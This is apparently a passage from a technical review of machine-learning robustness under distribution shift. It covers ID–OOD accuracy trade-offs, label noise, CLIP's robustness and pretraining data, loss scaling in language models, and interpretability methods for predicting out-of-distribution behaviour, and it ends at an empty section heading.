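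Although higher ID accuracy isn't a bad sign in this case, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that it can accompany lower OOD accuracy. They took ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, further training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy.

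The range of ID accuracies in this experiment was narrow, so they also trained sets of last layers, penalizing the layers in each set for relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a much wider range and showed a clearer pattern, in which OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy, peaked, and then fell as ID accuracy continued to rise.

A shortcut that reverses should produce such a trade-off. In the earlier worked example with a core feature and a shortcut, the weighting with the best ID accuracy is 0.7 points more accurate on familiar data than a weighting that ignores the shortcut, but 15 points less accurate after the reversal.

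Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these trade-offs because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the last layers trained for ten passes, the points no longer showed a falling pattern. They formed a vertical line instead, because ID accuracy was similar but OOD accuracy varied widely. Studies that first discard every model with less than the best ID accuracy miss the trade-offs for the same reason. Teney and colleagues make this criticism of *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of shortcuts in images, which tuned every method for ID accuracy and then found no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

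They describe five patterns that a plot of ID against OOD accuracy can show, along with a likely cause for each:

| Pattern across models | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift |
| Vertical line | Underspecification |
| No clear trend | Underspecification in a task where ID accuracy also varies |
| Falling line | Some features raise ID accuracy and mislead under shift |
| Flat line at low OOD accuracy | Shift so severe that almost nothing learned in training carries over |

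Teney and colleagues also found some inverse correlation in four of the five other datasets they tested, including Waterbirds and a task of classifying research papers by subject as the field changes over time. On both of these, ID and OOD accuracy often peaked at different points in training. These results show that trade-offs occur in datasets researchers commonly use, but Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they don't establish how common trade-offs are elsewhere.

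More recent image-and-text models show a similar trade-off. Yang and colleagues built SpuriVerse, a set of questions about images with misleading elements, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) on mixtures of these and ordinary questions. As the share of SpuriVerse questions rose, both models did better on kinds of misleading element they had not trained on, but worse on ordinary questions.

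### Label noise and nuisance features

Mislabelled training examples can also reverse the correlation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. A cow's core features do not predict the label "camel", so to fit a photograph of a cow with that label, the network has to memorise it using nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. This memorisation may hardly affect ID accuracy, but it leaves the network sensitive to shifts in the nuisance features.

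Their theorem concerns a linear classifier with nonzero weights on $m$ nuisance features. The sizes of these weights lie between $\tau$ and $M$. The shift changes only nuisance features, each by an independent random amount with spread $\sigma$. On average, weighted by the size of the weights, it moves them by at least $c$ in the direction that lowers the classifier's score. If $s$ is the highest score of any input that the classifier labels positive, and $s \le \tau c m$, then the shift changes the label of each such input with probability at least

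$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{m\,(\tau c - s/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

The condition $s \le \tau c m$ means that the combined effect of the nuisance features is at least as large as the classifier's margin. Many small weights can therefore be as harmful as one large one. Suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1, $c = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $s = 2$. The lower bound on the chance that the label changes is then 22% with 50 nuisance features and 99% with 100.

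More data can make this worse, since a larger dataset with the same rate of labelling errors contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, adding training examples raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. Adding examples raised both when the labels were clean.

Sanyal and colleagues found the same reversal in neural networks. They trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label, after corrupting each label with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fit all the training labels, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated when the labels were clean, and more weakly so when networks trained on noisy labels did not fit them all. Most curated datasets have far less label noise, so the result is better evidence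 that the reversal can happen than that it usually does. It still gives designers a reason to correct labels, or to stop training before the network memorises the errors.

### Whether the benchmarks test shortcuts

If shortcuts are common and harmful, we would expect fewer datasets to show a rising line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of these datasets do not test for shortcuts. A test set can expose a shortcut only if relying on the shortcut lowers accuracy there. Models that gain ID accuracy through the shortcut should then lose OOD accuracy, and the line should disappear. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, and find that most leading OOD datasets show accuracy on the line.

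*Spawrious* points out that the satellite test images, for example, come from later years but don't reverse the correlations in the training data. A model that associates a region with certain kinds of building can still do so on the test images.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays that used chest tubes as a cue, though doctors insert these tubes after diagnosis. The tubes predict the label well in hospital records, but undiagnosed patients, who need the model most, don't have them. A test set from another hospital with the same practice would contain the same shortcut, so models' accuracies at the two hospitals could follow a clear linear trend even if the models missed these patients.

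The objection seems right about what a tight line can establish, but a tight line doesn't prove that a benchmark lacks harmful shortcuts. If all the models compared relied on a shortcut to a similar degree, they could lose a lot of accuracy and still form a line. The slope and intercept would then reflect that loss, and the shortcut's effect would be detectable only by comparison with a model that avoided it.

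An average can also hide the failure within a single test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect that searches a test set for examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the OOD examples. An invented case shows how this is compatible with a rising line:

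| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Ordinary OOD images (60% of the test set) | 70% | 85% |
| Problem images (40%) | 60% | 50% |
| All OOD images | 66% | 71% |

The stronger model is more accurate under shift overall, but it is ten points worse on two fifths of the images. Because OODSelect searches for such failures, its results don't show how a randomly chosen subset would behave. But the images within each subset it found share recognisable content, so a practitioner whose users' data resembles one of these subsets could choose the wrong model by relying on average accuracy.

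*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that a question-answering model's score on a different dataset reflects how it will fail in use. It compares such scores with specific failures that researchers have already documented in these models.

### What to infer from ID accuracy alone

ID accuracy is most useful for choosing between models trained on the same data when the expected shift is mild, such as new images collected by the same procedure. Miller and colleagues suggest that if ID accuracy and accuracy under shift are linearly related for one shift, they probably will be for similar shifts. A hospital or mapping agency with labelled data from last year's shift therefore has some reason to expect the same pattern this year. Without such evidence, choosing the model with the best ID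 accuracy means guessing that the relationship holds for the expected shift.

Even where the line holds, the size of the drop in accuracy depends on the shifted test set as well as on ID accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are both attempts to reproduce the CIFAR-10 test set. The lines that Baek and colleagues fitted predict that a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 will have about 88% on CIFAR-10.1 and 84% on CIFAR-10.2.

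It is also often unclear which data count as ID for current general-purpose models. Miller and colleagues defined ID data by the task-specific training set, and noted that pretraining on other data already blurred the distinction. A chatbot's benchmark score is not ID accuracy in the sense the line requires, because the chatbot has trained on much of the web and then gone through several further stages of training. The score could still correlate with performance on other data, but the results for image classifiers are weak evidence that it does.

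Labelling a small random sample from the new source is often the better option. If a model gets 74% of 200 such examples right, its true accuracy there is probably between 68% and 80%. This range is about equally wide whether or not the models fall on a line, and calculating it requires only one model. But 200 examples are too few to measure accuracy on rare groups, so a practitioner who suspects a particular shortcut should also collect examples where it fails, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs taken before treatment.

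## How pretraining data change robustness

Pretraining on different data can lift a classifier above the line that relates ID to OOD accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined the effective robustness of a model $f$, its height above that line, as

$$\text{ER}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)),$$

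where $\beta$ gives the OOD accuracy that a line fitted to ordinary models predicts. If the line predicts 74% for a model with 90% ID accuracy and the model reaches 80%, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

A model can also rise above the line by getting worse on familiar data, so Taori and colleagues added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy itself. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In a test on neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to people, classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples were on average 6.7 points above the line, but those built on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate under this shift than the ordinary ResNet-50.

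### Few interventions moved models off the line

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. The developers of 86 of these classifiers had used techniques intended to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation. Most of these techniques gave little or no effective robustness on new, unaltered photographs. Robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (0.24), and robustness to adversarial attacks was not correlated with it (−0.05). Some techniques helped on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, where one form of augmentation gave a model 11.2 points of effective robustness.

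Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. Of two models trained on the same 300 million extra images, one scored 1.1 points above the line on ImageNet-V2 and the other scored 0.2 points below it. Shrinking the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its images lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

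CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was much further above the line. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million captioned images from the web. Training makes an image's representation similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other images' captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the task. CLIP lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet classifiers of the time.

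### Isolating the cause of CLIP's robustness

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution of training images, the training captions, the text prompts used for classification, and the training objective. The paper ruled out size without a new experiment, citing the earlier results on random subsets.

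One experiment tested whether captions make models more robust by training a CLIP model on captions and an ordinary classifier on labels, using the same 463,622 ImageNet photographs. The captions were the photographs' original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two kinds of model were roughly equally accurate under distribution shift, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions, made the CLIP models more accurate but no more robust.

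In the reverse test, Fang and colleagues removed nearly all the language from a dataset that does make CLIP robust, YFCC-15M, which contains about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They took a network pretrained on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

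Prompts made no real difference either. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred variations, including random words around the class names. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing random guesses into the predictions had the same effect. CLIP's training objective is contrastive, meaning that it pulls the representations of matching pairs together and pushes others apart. Networks trained on ImageNet with other contrastive objectives showed little or no effective robustness.

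The remaining explanation is the distribution of the training images. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers train on varied web images that nobody has sorted into classes. The experiments are good evidence that the choice of images affects robustness more than the language does. They are weaker evidence that the images help because they are diverse, since ImageNet and YFCC differ in many ways and no experiment varied diversity alone. The role of language also remained in dispute. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that captions do help, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

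### The choice of ID test set

Robustness is hard to compare across models trained on different data, because they may not share an ID test set. ImageNet is an ID test set for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but not for one trained on the Flickr photographs in YFCC. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet and YFCC models on ImageNet-V2. The YFCC models generally seemed more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, and the ImageNet models seemed more robust when the ID test set was drawn from YFCC. In both cases, the models that seemed more robust had relatively low accuracy on the "ID" test set because it was unlike their training data, so the line used to predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy gave too low a prediction for them.

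Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, one for each source of training data:

$$\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx w_1\,\text{logit}(\text{acc}_1) + w_2\,\text{logit}(\text{acc}_2) + b,$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is a change of scale much like the probit transform. In a comparison of models trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, this reduced the ImageNet models' effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2 from 3.9 points to 0.6. CLIP's advantage shrank as well. The correction doesn't lower CLIP's OOD accuracy, but it leaves less of that accuracy in need of a special explanation.

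### Why mixing sources can dilute robustness

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six data sources of 5 to 15 million images each, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and found that no source was best for every shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings and positions.

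Mixing two sources gave intermediate robustness rather than combining their strengths. Models trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, a collection of captioned web images, fell on a line between those for the two separate sources. Training on all 30 million images from both sources gave almost the same line.

A simple linear model shows why. Suppose that two classes differ along a direction $\theta$ in the training data, and along $\theta_{\text{ID}}$ and $\theta_{\text{OOD}}$ in the two test sets. Let $s$ measure how clearly the classes separate in each test set. After the probit transform, OOD accuracy is proportional to ID accuracy, with slope

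$$\frac{s_{\text{OOD}}\cos(\theta_{\text{OOD}},\theta)}{s_{\text{ID}}\cos(\theta_{\text{ID}},\theta)}.$$

The amount of training data cancels out of the slope. Mixing two sources averages their directions. For example, suppose $s$ is the same for both test sets, source A has a cosine of 0.8 with the ID direction and 0.6 with the OOD direction, and source B has cosines of 0.8 and 0.2. The slope is the OOD cosine divided by the ID cosine, so it is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. In an equal mixture, the ID and OOD cosines are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4, so the slope is 0.5.

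For a given shift, training on the mixture gives less robustness than training on the best source but more than training on the worst, which may be useful if nobody knows which shift to expect. Nguyen and colleagues also found that averaging the outputs of two models trained on separate sources gave results on the same line as a single model trained on the mixture. A designer can therefore estimate a mixture's effective robustness without training on it.

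Selecting images is an alternative to adding more. LAION's creators used an existing CLIP model to discard images that matched their captions poorly. In the linear model, such filtering improves robustness if the filtering model is more robust than one trained on the unfiltered data. Nguyen and colleagues had not confirmed that this condition holds for LAION.

### Removing images similar to the test sets

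CLIP's training data might have contained images like those in the test sets. ImageNet-Sketch, for example, consists of black-and-white drawings, which are rare in ImageNet but common on the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports a search of the training data for duplicates of test images from 35 datasets. The median share of test images with duplicates was 2.2%, and the duplicates rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. However, a training image can closely resemble a test image without being a duplicate.

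In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) measured how closely test images resembled training images by comparing their internal representations in a CLIP model. A model trained on LAION classified up to 69% of sketches correctly when the training data contained a near-copy, but 35% when the closest training image was fairly dissimilar. This correlation doesn't show that similarity caused the higher accuracy, because drawings that are common on the web may also be easier to classify.

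They therefore removed the similar images and retrained the model. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed far more than near-duplicates and left training data no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is. Deleting these 8.3 million images, out of 201 million, lowered accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would get about 14% on sketches. The original model exceeded that by about 36 points, and similar images accounted for only about 5 of them.

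Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged a gap in their method. If a test image was a drawing of a dog, they removed similar drawings of dogs but left drawings of other animals and objects.

### Removing a whole visual style

In a follow-up a year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, altogether. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate renditions from natural images. At least 6.4% of the images that the earlier experiment had kept were renditions. Using strict thresholds, they extracted 57 million natural images, mostly photographs, and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets.

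They then trained CLIP models on different sets of about 57 million images:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on random images, but slightly more accurate on natural images. Adding clear renditions was enough to restore accuracy, even though the strict thresholds kept ambiguous images, such as collages, out of the two mixed sets as well. The absence of ambiguous images is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

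On most rendition test sets, the model trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate as one trained on randomly sampled images, whether the training set had 4 million images or 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this ratio to hold at larger scales. That seems plausible, though OpenAI's training set was seven times as large as the largest one they used.

The two removal experiments are compatible. A CLIP model could often classify a drawing of a dog without having trained on similar drawings of dogs, but it did much worse if it had trained on no drawings at all. It may combine what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about drawing styles from drawings of other subjects. The 2023 study raised this possibility as an open question, and neither experiment tested it directly.

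### Loss-to-loss scaling in language models

Pretraining data have a similarly large influence on language models, according to Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They compared a model's losses on two datasets, much as the earlier studies compared its accuracies on two test sets. For models trained on the same data, the losses $L_x$ and $L_y$ on datasets $x$ and $y$ followed a shifted power law:

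$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y.$$

$E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that training on those data can reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the shape of the curve. For example, with invented values of $K = 1.5$, $\kappa = 0.8$, $E_x = 2$ and $E_y = 3$, reducing the loss on $x$ from 3.0 to 2.5 reduces the loss on $y$ from 4.5 to about 3.9.

The study used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. The main models were a Llama transformer with 417 million parameters and a Mamba model with 420 million. Mamba has a very different architecture, which processes text in order and updates a fixed-size summary instead of using attention. The table shows average losses after about 8 billion tokens of training. "General text" covers five text collections, and "benchmarks" the correct answers to five sets of questions.

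| Pretraining data | Model | General text | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

Switching architectures changed the benchmark loss by at most 0.16. Switching the training data from C4 to FineWeb-Edu lowered it by 0.74 for Llama and 0.87 for Mamba, although the loss on general text barely changed. About two thirds of Mamba's improvement came from MMLU, a set of exam questions. On two benchmarks of everyday situations, C4 gave slightly lower losses. As with the image sources, which dataset was better depended on the test.

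Changing the model size, the length of text a model can process, the learning rate or the weight decay hardly moved the curves. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, made only a small difference. Some models trained by other developers lay on noticeably different curves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because those models use the same weights to read and predict tokens, but they did not test this.

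These results concern the loss on correct answers, which can fall without the model answering more questions correctly. On one difficult science benchmark, Mamba never did better than chance, yet its loss still followed the power law. An average loss also can't show which rule a model follows when several fit the data, and in the parenthesis task the number of layers strongly affected which rule models followed. The models behind these results were also tiny by current standards and were all trained conventionally. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite work by Saunshi and colleagues in which gradually adding layers during training changed the relationship between loss and accuracy.

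### Training mixtures for physics models

A different mixture of training data can also change what a model does well without making it robust to conditions outside the range of the data. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, tested networks that use five initial snapshots of a physical system, such as a fluid or a wave, to forecast how it will develop. Their benchmark covers eight kinds of system and four versions of each of five architectures.

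Chu and colleagues built three training mixtures of equal size from the same three conditions: slow changes from a simple starting state, moderate changes from a moderately complex one, and fast changes from a complex one. One mixture favoured the simple condition, one was balanced, and one favoured the complex condition. The tests included speeds and starting states outside the training range. The table gives the average size of the forecast error relative to the size of the correct answer.

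| Test conditions | Mostly simple training data | Mostly complex training data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.240 | 0.224 | 7% |
| New combinations within the training range | 0.298 | 0.283 | 5% |
| Starting state outside the range | 0.304 | 0.288 | 5% |
| Speed outside the range | 0.436 | 0.424 | 3% |
| Both outside the range | 0.429 | 0.416 | 3% |

Complex data lowered the average error in every row, but the percentage reduction was smallest in the row with the largest error. Within rows, the complex mixture lowered the error by 9.5% relative to the balanced mixture for fast changes from complex states, but raised it by 7.6% for slow changes from simple states.

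Chu and colleagues also divided each model's error under shift by its own error on familiar conditions. For speeds outside the range, the average ratio rose from 4.3 with mostly simple data to 5.0 with mostly complex data. These averages overstate the typical increase in error, because a model with a very small error on familiar conditions can have a very large ratio. With the balanced mixture, the average was 4.8 but the median was only 1.9.

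Pretraining on other physical systems was no more reliable. At matched size, it made forecasts worse for 37.5% of architecture-system combinations. One architecture's error fell by 38% on one system and roughly tripled on another.

Chu and colleagues conclude that progress will require better learning mechanisms as well as more data and larger models. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that rebalancing familiar conditions did not make up for missing ones. None of the mixtures contained the out-of-range speeds, so the researchers did not test whether adding them would have closed the gap.

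### Coverage or transferable features

Pretraining data could make a model robust in two ways. The data might cover the conditions in which people later use the model, so that few inputs are truly out of distribution. Or they might lead the model to learn features that also work in conditions the data don't cover. Only the second would protect against a shift that nobody anticipated.

For large shifts, the evidence mostly favours coverage. The experiment on renditions supports it, as does CLIP's poor result on handwritten digits. CLIP classified only 88% correctly, less than a logistic regression on the raw pixels, and a search found almost no similar images in its training data. The paper that introduced CLIP concludes that the method does little to fix brittle generalisation and relies on the "naive assumption" that a large enough dataset will make all data effectively in-distribution.

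Some features do transfer from photographs to renditions, however. The model trained without renditions still classified 17.8% of them correctly, far more than guessing would on test sets with hundreds of classes. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so transferable features reduce the coverage a designer needs. An estimated 8% to 14% of the images in the random LAION sample were renditions, and the model trained on it did almost as well on renditions as the one trained on the set with 23%. A designer who can anticipate a likely condition should probably include some examples of it, even if they make up a small share of the data.

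Later training can undo much of the robustness gained from pretraining. When CLIP's developers fitted a new final classifier on CLIP's existing features to ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly and most of the effective robustness disappeared. The features had not changed, so the loss came from how the new classifier weighted them. In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), by contrast, fine-tuned models kept a significant part of their robustness. Developers who adapt a robust pretrained model therefore need to retest it under shift.

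## Predicting behaviour under shift from learned features

Testing a model under shift requires data from the new conditions, which a designer may not have. The designer could instead inspect what the model has learned, using only familiar data, and try to predict its behaviour under the new conditions. Networks that rely on different features should differ in their internal activity even when they give the same answers. Researchers have tested such predictions on small transformers, language models and image classifiers, with mixed results.

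### Attention heads that track nesting

Li and colleagues tried this on their parenthesis models, some of which learned to count parentheses while others learned to check nesting. They examined how each attention head distributes its attention at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. A position is a violation if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to that point. A model that only counts can compute its answer without locating the violations.

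A head tracks violations on a string if its attention weights on the violations are all above some threshold and its weights on the other positions are all below it, or the reverse. In the string `()))`, the last two positions are violations. A head that gives the four positions weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 tracks them, but a head with weights of 0.05, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 does not.

Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. No one-layer model had such a head or learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on OOD strings, where following the nesting rule perfectly would score 100%. About a third of the models that scored above 50% had no such head, perhaps because a network can also check nesting with almost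 uniform attention.

It is harder to rank models that were not used to fit the predictor. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Random ranking would give 0.5. In the last column, the predictor had not been fitted to any models with the same depth and weight decay as those it ranked.

| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New models, new settings |
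|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A designer who has already trained many models with the same settings can predict the rule better from the settings than by looking inside the network. Inspection helps when the settings are new, though 0.73 is far from reliable. The second row is a little disappointing for interpretability. Its simple statistics, such as the average position that a head attends to, include nothing about nesting, yet they predict the rule about as well as the head that researchers can explain.

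### Predicting a rule without implementing it

To test whether the models use these heads, Li and colleagues ablated them by making every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but OOD accuracy often changed a lot, in a direction that depended on the type of head. Some hierarchical heads always attend more to violations, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation. Others, called sign-matching heads, attend more to violations only if the last position is itself a violation, and otherwise attend more to the rest of the string. Models with sign-matching heads followed the nesting rule more after the ablation, so these heads interfered with the rule even though their presence was a sign that a model had learned it.

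However, Li and colleagues sorted the heads for this comparison by their behaviour on OOD strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. When they instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as a forecast must, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. So a head can predict a rule while working against it, but a designer would need OOD data to identify such heads.

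The ablations also show that a causal test on familiar data can reveal little about behaviour under shift. Across models, the effects on familiar and OOD accuracy correlated at only 0.24. If removing a mechanism doesn't change accuracy on the usual test set, a designer could easily be wrong to conclude that the mechanism doesn't matter. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable elsewhere.

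They repeated the analysis on their 79 question-formation models. Here they looked for a head in the first three layers that gives the main clause's auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had one. The precision and recall that Li and colleagues report (0.76 and 0.85) imply the following approximate counts:

| | Leaned towards the hierarchical rule | Did not | Share hierarchical |
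|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the head | 45 | 14 | 76% |
| Models without it | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All models | 53 | 26 | 67% |

Finding the head raises the estimated chance of the hierarchical rule only modestly, from 67% to 76%, while its absence is more informative. Ablating these heads changed average out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on familiar inputs perfect, so the heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule.

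The signal may be weak partly because the head's own role is ambiguous. In every familiar sentence, the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary. A head that attends to "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" could be following sentence structure or word order, the two rules the experiment is supposed to separate. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty with a translation model. Suppose that in the training text every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form might respond to doctors or to men, and no training sentence can settle which. An explanation of a network can therefore be underspecified in the same way as the network's rule.

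### Causal features as predictors of correct answers

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, judged causal analysis more favourably, but for a different prediction task. They tried to predict which of a single language model's answers to unfamiliar inputs were correct, working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

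Huang and colleagues start with a hypothesis about the intermediate steps of a task. For example, to decide whether a price lies between two bounds, a model might check whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then combine the two results. They call each intermediate result a causal variable and search for directions in the model's activations that carry it. They then test the hypothesis by copying the activation along those directions from one input to another. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change as the copied result implies.

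They then use the variable to estimate whether an answer to a new question is correct. The first estimator, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new question and record its answer and the activation that carries the causal variable.
2. Copy this activation into the model while it processes $k$ familiar questions that it answers correctly.
3. Count how often the output becomes what the hypothesis predicts.

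The score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i^*],$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the output after copying and $y_i^*$ is the predicted output. Suppose the model says that an item at 7 lira costs between 5 and 9 lira. Copying "above the lower bound" into a familiar question about a 3-dollar item with the same bounds should turn "no" into "yes". If copying has the predicted effect in 18 of 20 familiar questions, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer to the new question by some other route, which makes the answer less trustworthy.

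The second estimator, value probing, takes less computation. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from its directions, using familiar inputs that the model answers correctly. The score for a new input is the probability of the most likely value,

$$\max_i\, p_i(x).$$

Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give a score of 0.98, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.55. The score is low when the activation lies between the usual values, and may also be low when it lies outside their range.

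The table shows the AUROC of these and other methods for ranking correct answers above wrong ones, on four of the ten shifts that Huang and colleagues tested. The two probes in the table predict directly whether the answer is correct. "Background" means the part of the activations outside the causal variable.

| Method | Prices, new currency format | Choosing the right name, new language | Facts, new worked examples | Exam questions, distracting text |
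|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Probe on the background | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Probe on the causal variable | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts and averaged 13.84% better than earlier methods. Value probing was usually the weaker of the two estimators. On familiar inputs, causal methods had a much smaller advantage, and on exam questions the model's own confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.81 against 0.79).

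Locating the causal variable does not seem to be enough to predict behaviour under shift. On price questions, a probe on this variable had an AUROC of 0.96 in the familiar currency format and 0.69 when the format changed. The AUROC of counterfactual simulation fell less, from 0.91 to 0.86. Much of the simulation's robustness therefore seems to come from testing what the variable does, which a probe trained on right and wrong answers does not do.

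The method has two limits that matter for shortcuts. First, someone has to propose the intermediate steps, which is easy for prices but hard for international law. For the exam questions, Huang and colleagues could use only the shared multiple-choice format. Second, the estimators can miss a variable that has the wrong value but otherwise works normally. If the model consistently misjudges the lira price as too low, copying that result elsewhere will still have the expected effect, so the wrong answer will get a high score.

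### How the two findings fit together

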